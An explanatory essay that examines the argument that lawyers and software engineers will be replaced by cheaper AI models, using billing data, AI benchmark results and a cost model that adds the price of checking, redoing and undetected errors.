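# Whether Law and Software Engineering Can Be Automated, and Why the Argument from Cost Often Fails

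## The argument from cost and what clients pay professionals for

Lawyers and software engineers are well paid, and both work mostly in text. Language models now produce much of the same text, including contracts, court filings and working programs, for a few dollars or sometimes a few cents. Many people make the argument from cost, which is that buyers of legal and software work should replace the professionals with language models, or soon will, because the models are so much cheaper.

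Put as strongly as possible, it runs like this:

1. An hour of a professional's time costs the buyer a lot, and most pieces of work take many hours.
2. A machine makes the same output, good enough for the same use, for a tiny fraction of that price.
3. The buyer wants the output, and has no separate wish to employ a lawyer or an engineer.
4. So a buyer who replaces the professional saves nearly the whole difference, and competition will push the other buyers to follow.

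The words "good enough for the same use" are necessary because otherwise the comparison is only between a sound contract and something that looks like one. When they are included, anyone who fully accepts the first three statements will struggle to explain why the buyer should keep paying.

### What the professional costs and what the machine costs

The average American lawyer charged $362 an hour in October 2026, up 4 percent in a year, according to Clio's *How much should I charge as a lawyer?* (2026), which draws on billing data from tens of thousands of legal professionals. Rates ranged from $132 for juvenile cases to $484 for corporate litigation. Clio's data come from law firms that buy its software, but an independent survey gives similar numbers. Clio's average for Michigan is $305, and the State Bar of Michigan's *2026 Economics of Law Short Report Now Available* (2026) gives a median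 of $283 for lawyers in their first two years and an average of $384 for veteran lawyers.

Large companies pay far more. ComplexDiscovery's *One benchmark, three directions* (2026) reports that corporate legal work by partners and junior lawyers averaged $936 an hour in the first quarter of 2026, and that a quarter of New York partner billings exceeded $1,949. Those figures come from Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software vendor whose database holds over $230 billion in invoices. *BigLaw Billing Rates Surge Past $3,400 an Hour* found a few partners asking $4,000 an hour or more.

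However, the fee a client pays is higher than the lawyer's wage. The median American lawyer earned $159,670 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about $77 an hour over a full working year. Part of the difference covers rent, staff and profit, and part covers time that no client pays for directly. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 Clio study in which lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. They spent the rest of the day finding clients, doing administration and chasing payment. Clients paid $260 an hour, and the lawyers effectively received $25–40.

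The usual buyer of software engineering is an employer, who pays a salary. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, and the best-paid tenth earned more than $214,670, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The median is about $65 an hour, not counting benefits, equipment and office space.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest public models in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its main rival, Claude Fable 5.2, costs the same, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A million tokens fill roughly 1,500 pages, using the conversion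 in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, so a page written by either model costs less than three cents.

If a model reads a 600-page case file and writes a 30-page brief, the reading costs $3.20 and the writing 80 cents, $4 in all. A lawyer who spends twenty hours on the same brief at Clio's average rate for civil litigation, $368 an hour, charges $7,360. The $4 is too low, because providers also bill for the text a model generates while reasoning, and models often read the same material many times. But even at a hundred times that figure, $400, the model would cost about 5 percent of the lawyer's fee.

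The gap is narrower in software. A three-day programming task costs about $1,570 at the median wage. An AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own, running programs and reading the results) might read ten million tokens and write half a million to do the same task. That would cost $100 at Astra's prices, or about $32 if nine tenths of the reading is text the model has already processed, for which OpenAI charges 40 cents per million tokens. These quantities are illustrative and real tasks vary enormously, but an agent would have to be very wasteful to cost as much as the programmer.

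Prices are also falling. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Rejecting the cost argument because AI is too expensive is therefore likely to be a mistake soon, if it isn't already.

### Who makes the argument, and why it has force

The claim about what machines can do comes from leaders of AI companies. Curl and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predicts systems "smarter than humans by 2030", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who likens future models to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Neither remark mentions legal fees, but combined with a price of $40 per million tokens, they readily suggest that those fees will fall.

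Sellers of legal software make the argument more directly. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, observes that they tend to dismiss ordinary legal practice as full of inefficiencies, often to make their products look better. Some buyers have begun to act on the argument. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *How Lawyers Can Add Value in the Age of AI* quotes an executive in a company's legal department whose finance chief expects legal spending "to go down 30 percent".

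The fullest case comes from Richard Susskind, a long-standing adviser on technology and law, and the economist Daniel Susskind. In *The Future of the Professions*, a summary of their 2015 book of the same name, Susskind and Susskind (2018) describe two futures. In one, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the other, machines take over the work, either alone or with operators who are not traditional professionals. In the book, they expect the second to prevail over several decades. The tasks in which people keep an advantage will not grow enough to keep most professionals fully employed, according to the book as quoted in 2Civility's *Future Law*.

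Richard Susskind says more bluntly elsewhere that clients "don't want us. They want the outcomes we bring", and that the market will switch once another method delivers those outcomes reliably and more cheaply. This is a better argument than the numbered one above because it concerns what the client wants. It is also harder to satisfy, because the dispute must end well, whereas the simpler argument only requires a machine to write a good brief.

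Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. Susskind has written that little work may remain for traditional lawyers by 2035 if the leaders of most AI companies are right about the speed of progress. A reply in the Law Gazette points out that in 2008, in *The End of Lawyers?*, he had already raised the prospect of machines taking over, and that there are now more lawyers than ever. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10 percent more software developers in 2035 than in 2025. This evidence is inconclusive, because the models of 2008 could not draft a brief and official projections can miss an abrupt change.

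The argument has moral weight because so many people get no professional help at all. Tens of millions of Americans face legal problems without a lawyer because they cannot afford or find one, or do not realise that their problem is a legal one (Brescia, 2025). Curl and colleagues report that more than 70 percent of defendants in American debt suits lose by default because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated. Lawyers charge an average of $339 an hour for this kind of work, according to Clio. At that rate, three hours of work cost more than $1,000, so a person sued for $1,000 would lose money by hiring a lawyer for that long, even if the lawyer were certain to win.

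Without the machine, that defendant would have no help, so it is a weak objection that a competent lawyer would do better. The same goes for a small charity that needs a booking system and cannot pay a developer for two months. Cheap help can still do harm. Brescia adds that the technology often gets things wrong, and a wrong answer to a lawsuit may be worse than a late one.

### What a fee buys besides the document or the code

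Most of what a professional does before and after the writing never appears in the finished text. Clients often ask for something that does not match their problem. A shop owner might ask a lawyer for a stern letter to a supplier, and the lawyer might then learn that the shop depends on that supplier for half its stock and would do better to renegotiate. Developers constantly face such requests too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists analysing users' needs first among their duties, and says they ask how the customer plans to use the software before designing it.

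Someone has to make sure the work is right and keep it right. A lawyer reads the cited cases, and a developer tests the program and maintains it after release. The client also has to share confidential information. A lawyer has a professional duty to protect it, and courts generally protect what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. A software contractor with access to customer records usually agrees by contract to keep them confidential.

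Part of a lawyer's fee also pays for reputation, which may not reflect the quality of the work. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality well even after receiving it, and Curl and colleagues apply the term to legal services. Even a client who wins may be unable to tell whether the lawyer helped or hurt the case, so clients rely on stand-ins for quality, such as the prestige of the lawyer's law school.

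Finally, clients pay a lawyer partly to have someone they can pursue if the advice harms them. Pasquale warns that automated legal services can mislead users about their rights, while the services' terms block compensation for the harm.

Susskind would object that a trusted adviser is a means, and that people who defend the adviser mistake their way of working for what they deliver. He is plainly right about some of the items above, since nobody wants checking for its own sake. But a means can still be necessary. If the client needs the facts drawn out and the errors caught, something has to do both, and the comparison should include its cost.

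The table gives the terms that this comparison needs, with an example from each profession.

| Term | Meaning | In law | In software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One piece of work with its own result | Drafting a reply to a debt claim | Fixing a payment page that rejects valid cards |
| Job | The bundle of tasks, duties and relationships that one person holds | A junior lawyer who drafts, watches deadlines and calms the client | A developer who writes features, reviews colleagues' code and answers the phone when the system fails |
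| Output | What the professional produces | A brief | A program |
| Outcome | What the client wants from it | A settled dispute | A shop that takes orders online |
| Checking | Finding out whether a piece of work is good enough to use | Confirming that each cited case exists and supports the point | Running tests and reading the changed code |
| Credence good | A service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even afterwards | Advice to settle, when the client never learns what a trial would have brought | Security work, when a year without a break-in may be luck |
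| Accountability | An identifiable person or firm must answer for the work, and others can make them pay, repair it or give up a licence | A lawyer who misses a deadline faces a negligence claim and professional discipline | A contractor must repair defects at its own expense under the contract |

Discussions of replacement can easily confuse tasks with jobs. One partner at a midsize New York firm, quoted by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, thought that AI could do aspects of a junior associate's job but could not do the partner's. We can't tell from this how many junior associates the firm will need, because the claim covers only some of their tasks.

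### How law and software differ

The price comparison looks much the same in both professions, but the law restricts who may do legal work more tightly than who may write software. American lawyers typically need a law degree and a state licence, which usually means passing a bar examination, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers*. Giving legal advice on a particular case without that licence is unauthorised practice, and in some states a felony. Developers typically have a bachelor's degree, but for most of their work no law stops an employer from using someone without a degree, or a machine.

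Much legal work also has an opponent. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on which side has the better lawyers, as Curl and colleagues stress, so a brief that would have won last year may lose this year to a stronger one. They extend the point to contract negotiation, where each side tries to outmanoeuvre the other, but exempt work such as estate planning. Software also has opponents, mainly people who try to break into it, but a payroll program that pays everyone correctly does not get worse when a competitor's improves.

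Software is also easier to test than legal work. A developer can run a program a thousand times before a customer sees it, at almost no cost, and a failure is often obvious. A lawyer can't test a brief this way. A judge considers it once, months later, and may decide the case on something else. The cost argument is therefore more likely to succeed for software, although tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a program can pass all of them and still do the wrong thing for its users.

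Each step of the argument therefore leaves a question open:

1. The professional's hour is expensive. How much of that price pays for producing the text or code, and how much pays for things the buyer will still need?
2. The machine makes the same output for far less. How often is it really the same, and what does it cost to find out?
3. The buyer wants the output. Does the output still bring the outcome when no professional has worked out what the client needs, or when the other side owns the same machine?
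4. Replacement saves nearly the whole difference. Who pays when the work turns out to be wrong, and who keeps the money when it turns out to be right?

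## What AI can now do in legal and software work

The cost argument holds only if the AI's brief or program is good enough for the buyer's purpose, and tests of this have produced very different results. In April 2026, OpenAI's best model matched or beat human professionals in 85 percent of comparisons on one test. By that autumn, the best score on a test of tax work was 11 percent, achieved by a newer model. Both results can be right because the tests have very different tasks and standards of success.

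### Blind comparisons with experts

The 85 percent comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of computer-based office work that covers 44 occupations, including lawyers and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their real work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a memo, spreadsheet or set of slides. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete a task.

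To grade a model, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and compares two unlabelled products, one by the model and one by a professional, then picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders may sometimes have guessed which product was the model's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from September 2025, winning or tying 47.6 percent of comparisons with human experts. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports the newest comparison with human experts, in which GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.3 percent.

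These figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also has a stricter rate that counts only wins. Ties should count for the cost argument, because a buyer who can get equal quality at a twentieth of the price doesn't need the machine to be better.

The 220 tasks that experts graded in 2025 include only five per occupation, so models may do better or worse in law or software than the overall win rate suggests. The models also lagged far behind people on plain text in 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layout won them points on slides and spreadsheets even where the content was no better. That matters for law, because a judge cares much more about the argument in a brief than its formatting.

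A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the products with which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so many of the losing products were still usable. About 29 percent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23 percent, the new grader thought the model's product was better. Such disagreement is common, as two human graders gave the same verdict only 71 percent of the time.

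Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks as GDPval but compares models with each other and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus would beat the DeepSeek model about 82 percent of the time. The ratings don't measure how often either model would beat a lawyer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a GDPval-AA rating where the April announcement had given a win rate against experts, so the newer numbers can't be used to extend the older series.

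### Software tasks and paid projects

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate how its success rate falls as the human time rises. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may need only minutes to do so.

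In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold every year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

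METR's estimates depend on which tasks it uses. When it changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). These revisions are large but much smaller than the increase from one hour to 27 hours.

A more serious problem is that few employers would be happy with a developer whose work fails half the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at an 80 percent success rate instead. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam disputes what forecasters build on METR's measurements, not the measurements themselves. But the gap is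 a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "you can hand over any three-day job". Work inside a company rarely arrives as a self-contained task with a known right answer.

METR also tested models on tasks without a checkable answer. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on hard-to-score tasks.

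Ordinary coding benchmarks can quickly become too easy. Terminal-Bench tests models on practical jobs done by typing commands into a computer, and checks the results automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 percent on version 2.1 in July 2026. On the harder version 4.0, the same model scored 37.3 percent and its successor scored 57.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The successor also scored 53.3 percent on the main part of FrontierCode, where the standard is whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change.

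*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to judging work as a buyer would. It tested AI agents on real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video animation. Human evaluators judged whether the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released only two months earlier.

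A client who gave all these projects to the best agent would still get unsatisfactory work on nearly three in five, down from 39 in 40 a year earlier. The index includes little legal work, but it is good evidence that AI can do well on more than artificial exercises.

### Legal work

Several of the most careful studies of legal work tested models that are now badly out of date, so current models can probably do at least as well as those results show.

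*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal work. Sixty law students did four tasks, including drafting a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) and a contract, with or without GPT-4. Graders marked the work without knowing who had used AI. The students with GPT-4 were faster on every task, by about 12 percent on a client memo and 32 percent on the contract. Quality improved only slightly and inconsistently, and where it improved, the weakest students gained most.

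*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial, with better tools. Law students did six tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with Vincent AI. o1-preview was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI is a legal product that searches legal sources and bases its answers on them. Both tools clearly improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent with Vincent. The o1-preview group's work contained some invented material, while the Vincent group's contained about as much as the work of students without AI.

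These trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, while the cost argument is about removing the person. If a 140 percent gain in productivity went entirely into speed, the work would still take 42 percent of the original time. That is a big saving, but far less than the roughly 95 percent a buyer might hope for from replacing the lawyer.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, has compared AI with lawyers working without it. In its first *Legal AI Report* (2025), the best tool scored 94.8 percent on answering questions about documents, against 70.1 percent for the lawyers. The lawyers did better on redlining (comparing and marking changes to a contract), with 79.7 percent against 65. In a second report later that year, on legal research, lawyers scored 69 percent and four AI products, including ordinary ChatGPT, scored 74 to 78 percent. By 2025, then, AI had overtaken the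 lawyers on some of these narrow tasks, using models much weaker than today's.

Newer legal tests are stricter. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. It has 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice, and work that makes up a material fact or source gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. An older Harvey test, BigLaw Bench, gives partial credit. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Launches With 91.7% Benchmark Score* (Morano, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7 percent on it. With partial credit, every document could be missing something, so a firm couldn't necessarily send 92 percent of them to clients.

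### The tax test, and why the scores differ

Tax work is closely related to legal practice because it applies legal rules to a client's records. DAYJOB: Tax, one of the tests in Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, has 50 professional assignments involving 1,789 files, including individual returns, partnerships, estates and international tax. The agent must investigate the records and spot issues that the client may have missed. Surge scores each attempt against a list of things that good work must contain, called a rubric, and the attempt passes only if it earns at least 95 percent. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes on 10.8 percent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes on 4.8 percent.

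| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A self-contained task of about seven hours, with full instructions | An expert finds the product at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| METR time horizon | A software task with a checkable answer | The model completes such tasks half the time | Tasks of up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
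| Remote Labor Index | A real freelance project | Evaluators find the product at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | An assignment with client records and issues to discover | The work earns at least 95% on a rubric | 10.8% (autumn 2026) |

The pass mark probably explains much of the low tax score. On a rubric with twenty equally weighted points, a pass allows one miss. If a model gets each point right 82 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes about 10 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent per point, it passes about 74 percent. Real rubrics are more complicated and errors tend to cluster, but the general effect holds. A model can do most of an assignment correctly and still fail nearly every time, and a moderate improvement in accuracy can then raise the pass rate sharply.

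A 95 percent threshold seems reasonable for a tax return, because one missed item can bring a penalty. But Surge's ranking includes no human accountants, so it doesn't show how many of them would pass alone at the first attempt. GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's, so the model can win because the professional's work was worse, even if neither is fit to send.

In the 2025 GDPval results, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. A long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can make all the later work wrong.

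GDPval also gives fuller instructions than DAYJOB: Tax. It states each task precisely and supplies the context, whereas in the tax test, working out what the client needs is part of the assignment. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions. GDPval also leaves out work that involves talking to other people or relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words. A lawyer whose client walks in with a box of papers faces a task much more like the tax test than like GDPval.

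### What progress has overtaken

Some common claims about the limits of AI were accurate when first made but are now wrong. In the trial with GPT-4, AI helped lawyers work faster but hardly improved their work, while the trial with o1-preview and Vincent showed that it can improve the quality too. AI can also now manage more than short pieces of code. When experts compare a professional's work blind with a machine's, they no longer generally prefer the professional's, at least for well-specified tasks.

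Even people who follow the subject closely have made forecasts that were too cautious. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts made a month before felt "much too conservative". At the time of those forecasts, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend up to 2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The 27-hour figure from November came from a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but progress was clearly faster than the old trend.

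The objection that AI makes things up is weaker than it was, but it still has some force. The students who used Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as those who worked without AI, but a lawyer who files dozens of documents a year would still need to check each one for it.

Judging by Surge's results, AI still can't reliably complete a long tax assignment full of hidden problems, but that may soon change. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 23.8 percent on Surge's finance test and 22 percent on its healthcare test. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 42.5 percent and 48.3 percent.

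## The cost of a piece of work that has been checked and accepted

A buyer who gives a model a hundred assignments doesn't know in advance which ones it will get wrong, so someone competent has to check them all, and someone has to redo the ones that fail. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much of a model's price advantage on the GDPval tasks is left after paying for this checking and rework.

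### Adding the cost of checking and redoing

Their basic procedure is simple. An expert asks the model to do the task once and checks the result. If it is good enough, the expert uses it, and if not, the expert does the whole task. The cost depends on four quantities:

- M is the cost of the model's attempt.
- R is the cost of the expert's checking.
- w is the acceptance rate, the share of the model's work that passes the check.
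- H is the cost of having the expert do the task.

The buyer pays M and R every time. The work fails with probability 1 − w, and then the buyer pays H as well. On average, this gives:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

The experts took 404 minutes per task on average, which costs $361 at the median wages for their occupations. Checking took 109 minutes and cost $86. An attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, so the expert's work was 474 times as expensive. But GPT-5 won only 39 percent of its comparisons, and Patwardhan and colleagues use that win rate as the acceptance rate. If an expert redoes the 61 percent of tasks that are rejected, the expected cost of attempting, checking and redoing a task is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307, and having the expert do the task from the start is only 1.18 times as expensive.

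GPT-4o, an older model, was the cheapest at about 7 cents an attempt, but it won only 12.5 percent of the time. An expert who tried it first would spend $402 on average, which is $41 more than without it and the most for any of the models.

The expert can also ask the model to try again. The first attempt costs M + R. The second is needed only if the first fails, so it adds (1 − w) × (M + R) on average. The third adds (1 − w)² × (M + R), and so on. If the expert keeps asking until an attempt passes, the average total is (M + R) / w. For GPT-5 this is about $222, which raises the advantage to 1.63 times. For GPT-4o it is $689, nearly twice the expert's price.

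This calculation requires every new attempt to have the same chance of success, which is often unrealistic. Suppose a model passes 78 percent of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is 39 percent, but an expert who kept rerunning it on the second half would never get a passing result. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that experts can improve their instructions after seeing what went wrong, and that they check faster as they get used to a task. Both would make repeated attempts cheaper than calculated.

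### The break-even rate and the ceiling

Trying the model once saves money if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H, which means the acceptance rate w must be greater than (M + R) / H. Since M is tiny here, the break-even rate is about R / H, or 24 percent. Below that rate, the buyer spends more on checking than the accepted work saves.

The table shows results at other rates, keeping GDPval's averages and GPT-5's 76 cents. The last column adds a hypothetical $250 for errors that checking misses.

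| Acceptance rate | Expected cost | Advantage over the expert's $361 | Expected cost with $250 of expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | $361 | none | $611 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | $307 | 1.2 times | $557 |
| 60% | $231 | 1.6 times | $481 |
| 80% | $159 | 2.3 times | $409 |
| 95% | $105 | 3.4 times | $355 |
| 100% | $87 | 4.2 times | $337 |

Even a model that never fails and costs nothing to run is only 4.2 times cheaper than the expert, because the expert still has to check everything. The buyer can raise this limit, H / R, only by making checking cheaper or skipping it. Free checking wouldn't restore the 474-fold advantage either, because at an acceptance rate of 80 percent the expert would still redo one task in five, which limits the advantage to a factor of five.

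The ceiling is no higher for expensive professionals. If the same person would do or check the work, their hourly rate multiplies both H and R and cancels out, so the ceiling depends only on the hours. If checking the twenty-hour, $7,360 brief takes the same share of the time as in GDPval, the lawyer spends 5.4 hours on it, at a cost of about $1,990. With an acceptance rate of 80 percent, the brief costs about $3,460 on average with $4 of computing and about $3,860 with $400. Multiplying the computing bill by a hundred reduces the advantage only from 2.1 to 1.9 times.

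The client would still save at least $3,500 on one brief, which is a strong reason to use the model. But the saving is a poor argument for doing without the lawyer, who would still work an average of 9.4 of the original twenty hours.

Dropping the check makes sense when bad work does little harm. At an acceptance rate of 80 percent, a buyer who uses everything unchecked saves $158 per task in checking and redoing, but one task in five goes wrong. The buyer comes out ahead if each failure costs less than about $790. Many internal summaries probably meet this condition, but few court filings do.

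### What the buyer is willing to accept

A win rate is only a stand-in for an acceptance rate, because most buyers don't need work that beats an expert's. Only about 29 percent of the ratings of GPT-5's losing products were bad or catastrophic. If a buyer would accept all the rest, about 82 percent of GPT-5's work passes. Changing only the buyer's standard in this way lowers the expected cost to $151 and raises the advantage from 1.18 times to 2.4 times.

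Newer models do well even by the stricter standard. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of the time, which would make it about 2.6 times cheaper than the expert if checking still cost $86 and computing about a dollar.

A demanding buyer may see much less benefit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own research, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. A model can fall short of that standard overall and still do some tasks well, so the result doesn't imply an acceptance rate of zero. But it is a reason to test the 85 percent figure in one's own office before using it.

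### Errors that get past the check

So far, the checker has caught every bad piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. A fuller formula adds the expected loss from them:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H + e × L

Here L is the loss from a serious error that nobody notices in time, and e is the additional chance of such an error compared with having the expert do the task. Who pays L depends on the law and the contract.

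As an invented example, suppose that using the model adds a 0.5 percent chance of a $50,000 loss to each task, which is an expected loss of $250. At an acceptance rate of 80 percent, the model would otherwise save $202 per task, so the buyer now loses $48 on average. Even at an acceptance rate of 100 percent, the buyer would save only $24. At 80 percent, the model saves money only if the added risk is below about 0.4 percent, or one task in 250.

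A buyer will struggle to find out whether serious errors are rare enough for automation to save money. If they occur in 0.5 percent of tasks, a trial of a hundred tasks will more likely than not contain none, so a firm could easily complete a successful pilot and still lose money on the full programme. If the worst likely loss from an error is $1,000, though, the same risk costs an average of $5 a task, and the buyer can ignore it.

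The additional risk can also be negative, because experts make expensive mistakes too. If their own work had a 1 percent chance of the $50,000 error and checked machine work had a 0.5 percent chance, using the machine would lower the expected loss by $250. Patwardhan and colleagues say they did not allow for bad human work, so their comparison understates the cost of the expert's work in this respect.

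### Other corrections to the estimate

They also left out the cost of checking human work, which supervisors often review. If every human product needs the same $86 check, the expert's price rises to $447. GPT-5's advantage then grows from 1.18 to 1.24 times, the advantage at an 80 percent acceptance rate grows to 2.5 times, and the ceiling rises to 5.2 times.

A bigger correction is needed for failed work, because the formula adds the full $361 whenever the model's product fails, as if the expert threw it away and started again. An expert can often fix a contract with one bad clause. If repairs cost half as much as the whole task on average, GPT-5's expected cost falls to $197, and the advantage is 1.8 times. There is then no break-even rate, since a check and a repair together cost $267, less than $361, and the buyer saves money even if nothing passes the first time. However, some drafts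 are so confused that repairing them takes longer than starting again.

Other corrections raise the estimated cost of using a model. Models fail most often on long tasks, which are also the most expensive to redo, so multiplying the average failure rate by the average cost underestimates the cost of redoing failed work. The $86 is also the cost of having graders compare products for a test. A lawyer who has to sign a filing may need to check it more closely, which would cost more.

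The hours and wages are also uncertain. Experts reported their own working times, although other experts reviewed those reports. Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate what such experienced people cost, but as with the lawyer's rate, using a higher wage would hardly change the ratios.

### What the computing costs

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only about fivefold a year two years later. None of the five tests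 covers legal work or programming, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year on a range of tests that included software engineering.

Cheaper computing barely changes the expected cost of the GDPval tasks. A 13-fold price cut would reduce the cost of GPT-5's attempt from 76 cents to 6 cents, but the expected cost only from $307 to $306. Raising the acceptance rate saves much more. Each percentage point saves 1 percent of H, or $3.61, which is nearly five times the cost of GPT-5's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that made it check its work more carefully, an improvement that would save about $18 a task. A sensible buyer will therefore often choose a stronger model or pay for longer reasoning.

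This helps explain why firms' bills have risen while prices fell. *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) adds that only older abilities become cheap quickly, while the newest models stay expensive because they need more computing. Software firms in particular run agents for hours at a time, often several at once. By April 2026, Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for the year (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool (The American Bazaar). Meta and AT&T also introduced limits (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). In October, Apple cut the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 (Blake, 2026, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*).

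Most firms spend far less. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the top 1 percent of firms by AI spending paid $7,449 per employee per month, but the median in the same data was $11.38, according to The Next Web. Use at OpenAI is much higher. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a company chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI runs the models itself, so its own cost may well be lower.

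The table compares these sums with the roughly $16,000 a month that an American software engineer earns, according to The Next Web. The table converts daily figures to monthly ones at 21 working days a month.

| Who | AI spending per person per month | Share of an engineer's pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | under 0.1% | The Next Web |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | 4% | The Next Web |
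| Uber, limit for one coding tool | $1,500 | 9% | The American Bazaar |
| Apple, limit for some engineers | $4,200 | 26% | Blake |
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | 47% | Ramp |
| OpenAI, median researcher | $12,600 | 79% | Willison |

If an engineer's work is worth what the firm pays for it, the third column is also roughly how much more accepted work the engineer must produce to justify the spending. The required increase is 9 percent at Uber's limit and nearly 50 percent at the top 1 percent of firms.

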